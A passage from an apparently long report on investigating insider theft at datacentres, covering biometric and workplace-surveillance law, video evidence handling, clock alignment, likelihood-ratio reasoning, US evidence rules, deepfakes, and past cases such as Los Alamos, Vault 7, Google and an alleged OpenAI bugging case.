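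The Act also limits how long a company can keep biometric data. Under *740 ILCS 14/15*, the company must publish a schedule for destroying the data once its original purpose has ended, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. If Koller's template served only to open doors, that purpose ends when she resigns. Once the template is destroyed, investigators who discover a theft three months later can no longer test how easily the reader confused her with a colleague.

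They would still have the door log and her staff photograph, because the Act does not count photographs as biometric identifiers. It does cover scans of face geometry, so the company should get her written permission before running face recognition on the photograph.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans employers from using AI to infer emotions from staff's biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, so a datacentre may not install software to detect nervous technicians. It also bans using biometric data to deduce whether someone belongs to a trade union. According to the law firm CMS, the Act's prohibitions have been enforceable since 2 February 2025.

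The Act allows some other uses but classes them as high-risk, including identifying people in footage by their faces without their active involvement, and using AI to monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour. A fingerprint reader that only confirms that a finger belongs to Koller is not classed as high-risk.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for biometric and employment systems as 2 December 2027. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

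Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an employer must tell staff and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Two competent people must each confirm a face match from such a search before anyone acts on it. A company has good reason to adopt the two-person rule now, because a single reviewer often picks the wrong face.

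### Hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket

The leading European case on secretly filming staff began with missing stock at a supermarket near Barcelona. Between February and June 2009 the manager identified losses of about €82,000. On 15 June he installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and hidden cameras above the checkouts. He told the staff only about the visible ones.

Within four days the hidden cameras recorded cashiers scanning goods for customers and colleagues and then cancelling the sales, so that people left without paying. They also recorded counter staff stealing with the cashiers' help. The filming lasted ten days. The company dismissed 14 employees, and several went to court, including the five who later brought the European case. The face of one of the five never appeared in the footage, but Spanish judges identified her part in the thefts from recordings of her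 till and the matching sales receipts.

The five applicants lost in the Spanish courts, won before a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights in 2018 and lost before its Grand Chamber the following year. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the Grand Chamber set out six factors for national courts to weigh. The last column of the table applies them to a datacentre.

| Factor | In the supermarket | For a hidden camera in a datacentre |
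|---|---|---|
| Notice | Staff knew only about the visible cameras | A policy that explains when the company may film secretly |
| Extent | Checkouts only, for ten days; three people saw the footage before staff learned of it | One room or rack, an end date and a short list of viewers |
| Reasons | Heavy losses and reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct | Missing drives, not a general fear of spies |
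| Less intrusive methods | Spanish courts found none that would work | A record of why searches, counts and visible cameras were not enough |
| Consequences | Dismissal, but no unrelated use of the footage | Use only for the suspected theft |
| Safeguards | Staff could complain to the data protection agency or sue | Approval by senior management and a way to complain |

The European Court of Human Rights accepted that warning the staff might have defeated the purpose, especially as several employees seemed to be stealing together. But it held that only an overriding need to protect significant interests could excuse the lack of notice, and that the slightest suspicion would not be enough. It also found that people can expect a great deal of privacy in toilets and cloakrooms, where a complete ban on cameras may be justified, still a lot in closed offices, and less where colleagues or the public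 can see them. A busy machine hall is probably more like the checkout than a closed office, though the public never enters it.

The court decided only that Spanish judges had struck an acceptable balance, so its judgment does not make hidden cameras lawful everywhere. Spain's data protection agency could still have penalised the supermarket for not informing its staff. Impunity Watch's *ECHR Rules Supermarket Cameras Don’t Violate Right to Privacy* reports that the court also found the trial fair, partly because staff could dispute the footage.

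The European Trade Union Confederation argued that workers have a right to know about monitoring beforehand, and that an employer that cannot tell them must at least inform and consult their representatives. The supermarket's union representative saw the footage only after the filming. A datacentre could tell a representative before it installs the camera, though one more person would then know about it.

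The supermarket thieves kept stealing, so the manager could still catch them after he noticed the losses. Someone who copies model weights may need to do it only once. A hidden camera could help identify who keeps taking drives from a media store, but investigators of a single copy depend on footage the visible cameras have already recorded.

### Trust, whistleblowers and false accusations

The ICO warns that excessive monitoring can damage workers' mental wellbeing and their trust in their employer. Less trust could also weaken security, because people who feel spied on may be less willing to report worrying behaviour by colleagues.

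Monitoring can also expose whistleblowers. If an engineer reports anonymously that the company has concealed a security failure, the door log may show who visited the compliance office the day before. Executives sometimes try to identify the author of a complaint. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague he had recruited. British regulators later fined him more than £600,000. It is hard to measure how many people stay silent because of monitoring, since they file no complaints.

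A larger archive also puts more honest staff at risk of false suspicion. Suppose each of 500 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance per shift of doing something that looks suspicious and that nobody can later explain, such as entering the wrong hall. Over 90 days, or about 54 shifts, roughly 26 of them would do so at least once. Over a year of 220 shifts, about 99 would. An investigator who searches a year of records for anything odd will therefore find many innocent suspects, and face recognition may add more, with a higher risk for some groups than for others.

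The security argument in reply is that recordings also clear people. If Koller's card opened the door at 01:52 and the company has deleted the footage, she can't use it to show that somebody else was carrying the card, but her card and account records would still count against her. Door cameras are also less intrusive than reading staff's messages, which a company might be tempted to do if it lacked good physical records. This is a strong case for cameras at doors and racks, but a much weaker one for filming break rooms or scoring everyone's behaviour.

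Several safeguards would reduce the risks without removing the cameras. The company can forbid anyone to use the records to identify a whistleblower, and give staff a way to report concerns that does not involve a badge reader. It can also require approval from someone outside the security department before anyone opens the archive, and let staff representatives inspect a log of every search. Investigators should start from a particular event, such as the copying of a checkpoint, and look only at the people and times connected with it.

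Automated decisions also need a human check. If a face reader fails to admit a worker, the ICO wants someone to review the decision quickly. It gives the example of an intercom through which a supervisor can let the worker in and enter the arrival time by hand. The door log should mark that entry as manual, because it shows only that the supervisor believed the caller was who they said they were.

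People also need a chance to contest what the records seem to show. The five supermarket employees could not watch the footage before they lost their jobs. The ICO wants workers to be able to see the results of monitoring and explain or challenge them. It warns that a simple fault, such as a computer resetting to the wrong time zone, can make records misleading. Investigators may reasonably ask Koller for her account first, so that she cannot fit it to the footage, but they should show her the clip before anyone decides whether to dismiss her, because she may recognise the colleague who borrowed her card.

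## Combining the records to establish who did it

Investigators should know how the clip from the hall door fits with the storage log, the door log and everyone else's movements that night before they show it to Maria Koller. They should collect these records roughly in the order the records will be lost, usually starting with video.

### Saving the footage

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a group of forensic specialists, publishes guidance on collecting video from recorders. Version 1.4 of SWGDE's *Best Practices for Data Acquisition from Digital Video Recorders* describes such video as perishable. It advises collectors to find out where the recorder is, since it may be at another site, and whether it still holds the relevant footage. It also advises them to note the date of the oldest recording and whether the recorder overwrites old video. If a suspicious visit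 took place 88 days ago and the site keeps footage for 90 days, investigators have two days to save the footage.

The 200 cameras in the earlier example produce 17.3 terabytes of footage a day, which takes almost five hours to copy even at a gigabyte per second. Investigators should therefore suspend deletion across the whole system, then copy the footage from the door cameras and from the night of the theft.

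SWGDE prefers the recorder's native file format, which is closest to the original recording, and recommends collecting the software that plays it. If there is time, the collector should also export a copy in an open format. Remote viewing apps are a poor substitute because they may deliver more compressed video with fewer frames. Removing the recorder's drives is also risky because some recorders may reformat a drive when it is reinstalled.

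The guidance suggests cutting the recorder off from outside networks to prevent tampering, but leaving active cameras connected. This makes particular sense when the thief may be an employee with a password.

A site's administrators cannot edit footage from other people's cameras, so it is a good check on the company's own recordings. SWGDE's *Guidelines for Video Evidence Canvassing and Collection* (2021) lists doorbell cameras, smartphones and social media among the possible sources. A datacentre could ask for dashcam footage from contractors' vans and for recordings from a business across the road.

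### When the copying happened

The storage log records the copy at 02:14, but investigators need to know whether that was when the copying started, when it finished or when the system wrote the entry. At 500 megabytes per second, a 2-terabyte checkpoint takes about 67 minutes to copy. If the copying started at 02:14, it ended at about 03:21, and somebody had to collect the drive after that. A person who left at 02:40 and did not return could have started the copy but could not have taken the finished copy out of the building.

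If the copying ended at 02:14, it began at about 01:07, 45 minutes before Koller's card opened the hall door. She could still have started it over the network or entered earlier without using her card, but the case against her would be quite different.

Time zones cause similar mistakes. Many storage systems log in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), while a door system may show local time. When the clocks go back in most of the United States, the hour between 1 and 2 a.m. happens twice, so an entry at 01:52 local time could refer to either of two moments an hour apart.

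### Measuring every clock

SWGDE tells collectors to compare the recorder's clock with an accurate reference, write down the difference and leave the clock alone. If the recorder shows 02:10:00 when the true time is 02:11:30, it is 90 seconds slow, and investigators add 90 seconds to its timestamps. They need to do the same for the door controllers, the storage system and the workstation.

The difference may have changed since the theft. A clock that gains two seconds a day gains 140 seconds in ten weeks. A clock that was wrong on the night may be right today because it has since reconnected to a time server.

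Events that both systems recorded on the night are a better guide to the difference between their clocks. Suppose the door log lists five openings, and the footage shows each one 88 seconds later by its own clock. Investigators can then line up the two records to within a second or so without knowing which clock was right. A login may line up the footage with the computer logs in the same way, if the camera shows the screen lighting up.

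Small clock errors matter most at busy times. In another invented example, a corridor camera shows somebody carrying a drive case into the hall at 08:00:00, during a shift change, and investigators want to know whose card was used. If the camera and door clocks may differ by up to 90 seconds either way, the entry could be anywhere in a 180-second stretch of the door log. With one person entering every 20 seconds, that stretch covers about nine people's entries. If investigators can narrow the possible error to five seconds either way, they need to check only 10 seconds of the log, which will usually include only one entry.

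Better export files would automate part of this work. *Recommendation* (Nadel, Laamanen et al., 2019), which NIST prepared with the FBI, recommends the export format of ONVIF, an industry forum for security equipment. The format requires a UTC time for every frame, and it records the recorder's clock time alongside a reliable outside reference time at the moment of export. Anyone who opens the file can calculate the clock's error at export, but not at the time of the theft.

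### Listing everyone who could have been there

Investigators start by using the door log to list everyone whose card had been used to enter the hall, but not to leave it, before the copying began. They then add visitors and their escorts, users of temporary cards, guards, holders of mechanical keys and anyone who came through the goods door. If the copy could have been made remotely, they also add people with network access and anyone who recently had a chance to plant a device.

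A head count from the footage shows whether the list is complete. If the log has 30 people in the hall and the cameras show 31, somebody is missing from the log. Until the numbers match, the list should include an entry for an unknown person.

Investigators should write down why they remove each name from the list of suspects. If Jonas Weber's card opened a door in another building at 02:15, that shows only where his card was, because he may have lent it to a friend to create an alibi. Footage of his face at that door then is a much better reason to remove him.

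### Trying to clear the leading suspect

Investigators should run the same checks on everyone on the list, even if they start with Koller because her account made the copy. If they check only her movements, anything slightly odd will seem to confirm their suspicion, and they won't know whether 10 of her colleagues did the same thing that week.

It also helps to decide what each record should look like if Koller is innocent, before looking at it.

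| Record | If Koller made the copy | If somebody else used her card and account |
|---|---|---|
| Door camera at 01:52 | Her face | Another face, or one turned away |
| Car park footage | Koller arriving before 01:52 | No sign of her |
| Her company phone | Probably connected at the site | Probably connected somewhere else |
| Her card at the exit | Leaves after the copying | Leaves after the copying |

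The record of her card leaving does not distinguish between the two explanations, because investigators would expect it under both. The car park footage could clear her, but the recorder will overwrite it as quickly as the footage that might convict her, so somebody has to save it on the first day. Investigators may need a clear legal basis to access the phone data.

The investigators should also ask her manager whether anybody told her to copy the checkpoint. An awkward five-minute conversation could end the case.

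### How likely it is that Koller did it

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence points to one person. It is the probability of the evidence if that person did the act, divided by its probability if someone else did. Suppose a face examiner would find this degree of similarity 80 percent of the time if Koller was at the door, and 0.8 percent of the time if somebody else on the list was. The likelihood ratio is then 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100.

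To use it, investigators need to know how likely Koller was to be the thief before they saw the comparison. The calculation works with odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If 40 people could have done it and all are equally likely, the odds that Koller did it start at 1 to 39. The face comparison raises them to 100 to 39, a probability of 100 ÷ 139, or about 72 percent. If the door records are so poor that 800 people could have done it, the odds start at 1 to 799, and the same comparison raises them only to 100 to 799, a probability of about 11 percent.

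The same face comparison makes Koller the probable thief in one building but fairly unlikely to be the thief in the other. With 799 other people on the list, several of them will probably look as similar as she does. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that she is about 99 percent likely to be guilty just because an innocent person would rarely look so similar.

Further evidence multiplies the odds again. Suppose car park footage shows the person from the door clip getting out of a small red car. Koller drives one, and so does about one in 20 of her colleagues, so the footage multiplies her odds by about 20. On the list of 40, her odds become 2,000 to 39, or 98 percent. On the list of 800, they become 2,000 to 799, or 71 percent.

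Cutting the list from 800 to 40 therefore helped investigators about as much as the evidence from the car. A site that can prove who was inside gets this benefit in every investigation. But once investigators have used the door log to shorten the list, they can't count Koller's appearance in the log as further evidence against her.

### When the sum is wrong

Multiplying ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. If a colleague recognises Koller in the same blurred frame that the examiner used, the two identifications are not independent, because an unlucky camera angle could mislead both people.

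Cards cause a similar problem. Suppose staff use the same card to open the hall and to log in at a workstation, and Koller's card was used for both. Anyone holding her card and PIN could have done this, so the two events are not independent evidence against her. If each event alone has a likelihood ratio of 20, and the login adds nothing to the door event, the combined ratio is still 20. An investigator starting with 40 equally likely suspects would then put the probability that Koller did it at 34 percent. Multiplying the two ratios would give 400 and wrongly raise the probability to 91 percent.

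A thief who uses a borrowed badge may also be missing from the list. The calculation then divides 100 percent of the probability among 40 innocent people, and no evidence can raise the thief's probability of guilt because the calculation leaves the thief out.

Investigators can allow at the start for the possibility that an unlisted person borrowed a badge. Suppose they give this a 10 percent chance and treat each of the 40 badges as equally likely to have been used. Koller then starts at 2.25 percent, and an unknown person with her badge starts at 0.25 percent. Door events, PIN entries and card logins fit both explanations equally well. Even if these records ruled out every other badge, Koller would still be only nine times as likely as the borrower, so her probability could not rise above 90 percent. Only evidence about the badge user's body, such as a face or fingerprint, can distinguish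 Koller from the borrower. If the borrower chose her badge because they look alike, even the face comparison would favour Koller by a factor far below 100.

The ratios are often rough guesses. If the ratio for the face comparison could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, the probability on the list of 40 ranges from 20 to 96 percent. An investigator who reports "72 percent" without this range claims far more precision than the evidence supports. The calculation is probably most useful for finding which assumption the case depends on, so investigators know what to check next.

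### From being there to doing it

Even if the person at the door was certainly Koller, she and 39 other people may have been in the hall for good reasons, so investigators need records of the theft itself.

| Record | What it can show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Console login | An account was in use at a particular workstation | Somebody else used an open session |
| Rack-door event | A credential opened a particular rack | The technician opened the wrong rack by mistake |
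| Drive removal | A drive with a known serial number left the array | The drive failed, or a technician replaced it |
| USB device record | A particular device was connected to a particular computer | The device had a legitimate use or belonged to somebody else |

The USB record can identify a particular drive. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), an article for judges and lawyers, gives the example of a printout from the registry, a database that Windows keeps. The printout shows a USB drive's manufacturer, model and serial number, and the time it was last connected. That time may change if somebody plugs the drive in again during the investigation, so a forensic specialist should copy the workstation's disk before anyone uses the machine.

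The registry entry does not show what was copied to the drive, but the other records can show much of it. Suppose the corrected times show a login at the workstation in cage B at 02:09, a new USB drive at 02:12, a read of the whole checkpoint from 02:14 to 03:21 and the drive's disconnection at 03:23. Suppose also that the aisle cameras show the person from the door clip sitting there throughout. Somebody controlling the workstation from home could have started the copy but could not have plugged in the drive, so remote access alone cannot explain what happened.

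The serial number may then link the drive to a person. Purchase records could show that the company issued it to Koller, or police could find it in her flat. If it turns up in Weber's locker instead, investigators have to explain how it got there.

When a drive is missing from an array, the useful sequence of records is a log entry showing that the rack was opened, a report from the array a few seconds later that the drive was removed, and footage of someone's hands at that rack. A repair order for the same drive would probably explain all three.

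### Reporting a face comparison

Under forensic guidance, examiners should generally report how strongly the images support one explanation over another, rather than declare that the person is Koller. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes has a verbal scale for likelihood ratios, which measure this support. A ratio between 10 and 100 is moderate support, and one between 100 and 1,000 is moderately strong.

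The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, an American body, recommends comparing features such as the ears, nose and scars one by one. It discourages examiners from identifying people by measuring distances on photographs, because the lens and the angle of the head affect the measurements.

In a useful report, the examiner lists the differences as well as the similarities, describes how the image limits the comparison, and discloses what they already knew about the case. The examiner also states whether the alternative to Koller is somebody else on the list of 40 or a random member of the public. This matters because, if most of the 40 are women of her age, a random member of the public would on average look less like her than the others on the list would.

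The examiner should not state the probability that Koller is the thief, because that probability depends on the length of the list and on the other records, which the examiner hasn't assessed. Similarity scores from software need the same care, because a score of 0.93 does not mean a 93 percent chance that two faces belong to the same person.

### Custody of the evidence

A chain of custody is a record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. RCFL, a network of American computer forensics laboratories, advises police to keep the retrieved video as the master evidence, in the recorder's native format where possible. Examiners can then enhance or convert copies without altering the master.

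The collector should calculate a hash of each file immediately after exporting it. If a copy has the same hash six months later, it is identical to the export. The hash can't reveal changes made to the recording before the export, so two people should do the export together, and neither should be on the list of suspects or normally manage the cameras.

SWGDE also recommends collecting the recorder's logs. If footage is missing, the logs may show whether it expired on schedule or someone deleted it manually.

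### Bringing the records into an American court

A company's disciplinary hearing can usually consider any records that seem relevant, but in an American federal court the Federal Rules of Evidence govern what the jury sees. Under Rule 901(a), the party offering an item has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. A party can meet this low standard under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result, a method well suited to door logs.

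Authenticating a record used to require a witness, even if nobody seriously doubted the record. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* gives the example of the court-martial of Chelsea Manning, a US soldier who leaked classified documents. The judge would admit an archived web page only if a custodian travelled from San Francisco to Maryland to authenticate it.

Since December 2017, two rules have let a written certificate replace that witness:

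- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process or system generates. Joseph, in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, lists a security system's entry and exit records among his examples.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The certificate usually states that the copy and the original have the same hash.

The certificate has to contain what the witness would have told the court. Following Joseph's advice, a certificate for a door log would describe the signer's qualifications, how the system records entries and how the signer produced the printout. The company must also give the other side reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the evidence. If the controller's clock ran 25 minutes slow, the certificate should say so and explain the correction, because a defence lawyer who finds the error first will use it to attack the whole log.

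Certification deals only with authenticity, so the other side can still object that the evidence is irrelevant or is hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. A card number and time recorded by a machine are not hearsay, because no person stated them. But a receptionist's note that "Temp 17" went to Weber is a person's statement, so the company would need a hearsay exception, such as the one for business records.

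A certificate also does not connect a record to a person. In *United States v. Browne*, a case about Facebook messages, prosecutors had to show that the defendant was the person using an account in the name of "Billy Button". They relied on his admission to the police, victims who had met him and a phone at his home. Prosecutors would likewise need further evidence that Koller was carrying the card in her name.

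In criminal trials, defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. A badge administrator can certify how the system recorded a card at 01:52. If prosecutors want the administrator's opinion that the door stayed open long enough for two people to pass through, the administrator must testify in person and answer the defence's questions.

### Face recognition output as evidence

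The judges and lawyers who draft changes to these rules have been considering AI evidence for three years. They worry that prosecutors could present a face recognition match through a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Rule 702, the usual reliability test for expert evidence, may not clearly apply to such a witness. A certificate under Rule 902(13) shows that the output is authentic, but not that it is correct.

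The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the standard for expert testimony to AI output even if no expert testifies. Under the revised draft of May 2026, the party offering the output would ordinarily have to call an expert who can explain how the system produces reliable results. According to the accompanying note, courts should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. A datacentre that had already tested its software on its own door footage would be in a much stronger position.

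The earlier draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that this draft could impose a higher standard on ordinary surveillance footage. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. This should ease the concern about plain video, but cameras that use AI to sharpen faces or count people could still cause disputes.

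Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the earliest the rule could take effect was more than three years away.

### Fabricated video

An insider could use generative AI to fabricate a clip that frames a colleague, or could claim that real footage of their own theft is fake. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes a court case of each kind. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California judge noticed that a speaker's mouth movements did not match the words, concluded that AI had altered some of the evidence and dismissed the plaintiffs' case. In the Canadian case *R. v. Flett*, the accused argued that Snapchat videos showing them with a handgun were deepfakes. The court rejected this, partly because witnesses confirmed that the videos matched the accused's appearance at the time of arrest.

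The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a proposed Rule 901(c), which would give American courts a two-step test. Someone who claims that footage is an AI fabrication would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Pointing out that deepfakes exist would not be enough. The party offering the footage would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901(a) sets. In its note, the committee warns that a witness who vouches for the footage will not ordinarily meet that standard, because the witness may have been fooled too.

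The committee is keeping the draft in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. Only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo* reports that, at a meeting in Boston in October 2026, an OpenAI policy adviser said she did not expect a scientific way of detecting AI images in future. A Meta manager said that people could no longer tell the latest models' output from real media. The law firm Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes the committee as apparently split. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the AI rules.

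The small number of challenges is somewhat reassuring, though a survey of judges misses fakes that nobody noticed. If software can't reliably detect fabricated footage, a company has to be able to show where its footage came from.

ONVIF's export format allows the recorder's software to digitally sign a video file and can include the name of the person who exported it. As with the access cards that sign a challenge, anyone with the public key can verify the signature and confirm that the file has not changed since it was signed. A signature added at export does not protect against earlier changes to the recording. Some cameras avoid this by signing the video as they record it, using a key that stays inside the camera.

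A valid signature from the camera is good evidence that nobody edited the video after it was recorded. It doesn't show that the camera's clock was right or that the lens was pointing at the hall rather than at a screen, and it has no value if somebody has stolen the signing key. Many recorders convert video to save space, which can break the signature, so the buyer should check that a clip's signature is still valid after the clip has been through the whole system.

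Unsigned footage can still be convincing if other records agree with it. To falsely place Koller at the door at 01:52, a forger would need to fake the door footage, aisle footage showing the same person a few seconds later, and a door sensor record of an opening of the right length. The forgery could still be exposed if a contractor's dashcam had filmed the real thief in the car park.

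## How past investigations named a suspect, or failed to

There is no public case of model weights being stolen from a datacentre, so the closest evidence of how well access records identify a suspect comes from investigations into other losses. Five of these concerned nuclear weapons data, CIA hacking tools, Google's chip designs, conversations at OpenAI and parts from customs computers. The accusations in the last two, both from 2026, have not been proven.

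### Los Alamos and the missing sign-out sheet

On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in New Mexico, staff went to a vault to secure two hard drives and found them gone. The pocket-sized drives held classified data on nuclear weapons and belonged to a team that responds to nuclear emergencies.

The laboratory did not tell the Energy Department until 1 June, partly because the fire had forced the site to close. Investigators lost more than three weeks because of the delay.

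Energy Department officials told Congress that 26 people could enter the vault without an escort and did not have to sign the drives out. The laboratory therefore had no record of who had taken them. Staff reported last seeing the drives on 7 April. If each of the 26 entered the vault once a week, they made about 110 visits in the month before anyone noticed the loss, and someone could have taken the drives on any of those visits.

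On 16 June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, in an area that investigators had already searched. The searchers may have missed them, but it seems more likely that somebody put them there afterwards. By then the FBI had been investigating for about two weeks. A temporary camera, or a guard writing down who came and went, might have identified anyone who brought them back.

Agents questioned staff and gave some of them polygraph tests. The investigation found no evidence of espionage, prosecutors brought no charges, and the authorities never publicly named anyone as the person who moved the drives. Recovering the drives could not show whether somebody had copied them while they were missing.

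### Vault 7 and the deleted logs

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The documents came from an internal network where the agency's programmers built the tools, in guarded offices that only cleared staff could enter.

A CIA task force examined the loss that October, and Senator Ron Wyden released parts of its report in 2020. Users of the network had shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, did not monitor user activity and kept poor server logs. It learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, about a year after it happened. The task force could only estimate that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

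Investigators suspected Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had quarrelled with colleagues and managers before resigning in November 2016. Prosecutors said that on 20 April 2016 he used administrator access that his managers thought they had removed. He reverted the system to an earlier state in which his old permissions still worked, copied a backup dated 3 March, restored the system and deleted the logs of his actions.

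FBI specialists reconstructed these steps from traces left on his workstation and from when someone last opened the backup file. An early FBI affidavit wrongly put the copying in early March, close to the date of the backup itself. A six-week error like this would lead anyone relying on door records to check who was in the building on the wrong day.

At the first trial, in early 2020, Schulte's lawyers argued that the network was so badly controlled that many other people could have taken the files. They also pointed to a colleague whom the CIA had placed on leave, partly because it doubted that he was cooperating fully. The jury convicted Schulte of lying to the FBI and of contempt of court, neither of which required proof that he had taken anything. It deadlocked on the other eight counts. Jurors do not have to explain a deadlock, so the weak logging may be only part of the reason.

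A second jury convicted him on all nine counts before it in July 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered a separate conviction for images of child abuse.

Prosecutors had no log or footage of the files leaving the building, so they relied on circumstantial evidence to connect Schulte with WikiLeaks, including what he had done on his computers at home. Door records would have done little to show who took the files, because Schulte and the colleagues whom his lawyers wanted the jury to consider as suspects were all employees at their own desks.

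### Google and the borrowed badge

At Google, the computer records were fairly good, but the badge record was false. Linwei Ding uploaded material to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, prosecutors said he first copied the material into the Apple Notes application and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid being caught.

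A Google investigator questioned the engineer on 8 December 2023. The San Francisco Standard's *Former Google engineer stole confidential AI information for Chinese company, feds say* (2024) reports, citing the indictment, that he said he had saved the files as examples of his work and was not planning to leave. Within a week he had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and he resigned on 26 December.

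Three days later Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company. Company officials then looked at surveillance footage. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* reports, citing the indictment, that the footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at his building while Ding was in China. The colleague allegedly did this three times in the week of the interview.

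The footage was therefore about three weeks old when Google needed it. A site that deleted its recordings after two weeks would have been left with three badge records placing Ding in California. If somebody had stolen a drive from that building in the same week, investigators working from the door log would have listed Ding as present.

Google looked at the footage only after it had other reasons to doubt him. Nobody routinely compares every badge scan with the face of the person holding the badge, so a false scan by someone not under suspicion would probably not be noticed before the recording expired.

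The false scans hid where Ding was in December, and the uploads in the indictment had ended seven months earlier. The cloud account connected him to the theft. The FBI searched his home on 6 and 13 January 2024 and, according to The San Francisco Standard, found an account with more than 500 confidential Google files. A second indictment, summarised in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, raised the number to more than 1,000 and charged him with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

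His lawyers argued that the files were not trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could read them. The trial was therefore largely about whether the files were trade secrets, and much less about who had copied them. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each trade secret count up to 10.

### OpenAI and the room without a camera

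On 30 September 2026, security staff at OpenAI found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind the television. The circuit board inside sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Investigators believe the recorder had been there for about two days. The early discovery is a good argument for regular sweeps, because the footage from nearby cameras was still recent.

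In *USA v. Alfozan*, federal prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty.

The conference room had no camera at the time, so no footage shows anyone installing the recorder. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room during September. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, counts nearly a dozen occasions, while *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, from the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, counts eight. According to the complaint, he had no authority to enter the room, which only executives and their assistants could book.

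But he worked for the company, and a count like this means little until investigators know how often his colleagues went through the same door.

After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On 5 October it allegedly filmed Alfozan entering the room and looking behind the television. This is much stronger evidence than the corridor footage, because few people unaware of the recorder would have a reason to look there. The footage still does not show who installed the recorder, and someone asked to fix the television might look there too.

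The camera worked because whoever planted the recorder was likely to come back. According to prosecutors cited in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, Alfozan's notes suggested he meant to retrieve his devices before leaving the company. Where the law allows hidden cameras, an operator that finds a keystroke recorder in a machine hall could also film the spot before telling staff.

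On the same day, staff opened a bag that Alfozan had left in another room. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that they found a similar recorder in it, along with his wallet and identification. Unlike the footage, the bag connects him directly with a recorder of this kind, provided nobody else put it there. To rule that out, OpenAI would need to show who had handled the bag and who could have reached it.

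### What the searches and prompts add

The complaint also relies on questions typed into computers. Kikar HaShabbat dates the first set to between 17 August and 16 September, when Alfozan allegedly asked an internal productivity tool where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings a particular room would host that day. Any one of these questions could come from an employee looking for a place to meet.

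The second set of prompts is harder to explain innocently. Between 24 and 30 September, somebody asked an AI chatbot how to build a continuous recorder, make it start when people spoke and encrypt its memory card. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that some of the prompts mentioned the MAC address of the recorder that OpenAI found. A MAC address identifies a piece of network hardware, so whoever typed those prompts was apparently working with that device.

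However, the chatbot account was associated with Alfozan's wife. Investigators say it shared several identifiers with his account, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. A shared computer or home network would probably produce the same result, so the identifiers link the account to the household more clearly than to either person in it. The office footage helps to single out Alfozan because cameras recorded him near the room and later inside it, and each set of records is much more convincing alongside the other.

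OpenAI said in a statement that it used its own AI models to understand the device and where it came from, "identifying that a specific employee had planted it a few days earlier". Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and OpenAI did not respond to a request from the Los Angeles Times for more information. The evidence described in press reports of the complaint does not depend on a model's conclusion.

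It is unclear whether the models produced his name before anyone reviewed the corridor footage. If they did, the reviewers may have checked only his movements. This objection applies less to the conference room camera, because it recorded something he did later.

### What prosecutors found afterwards

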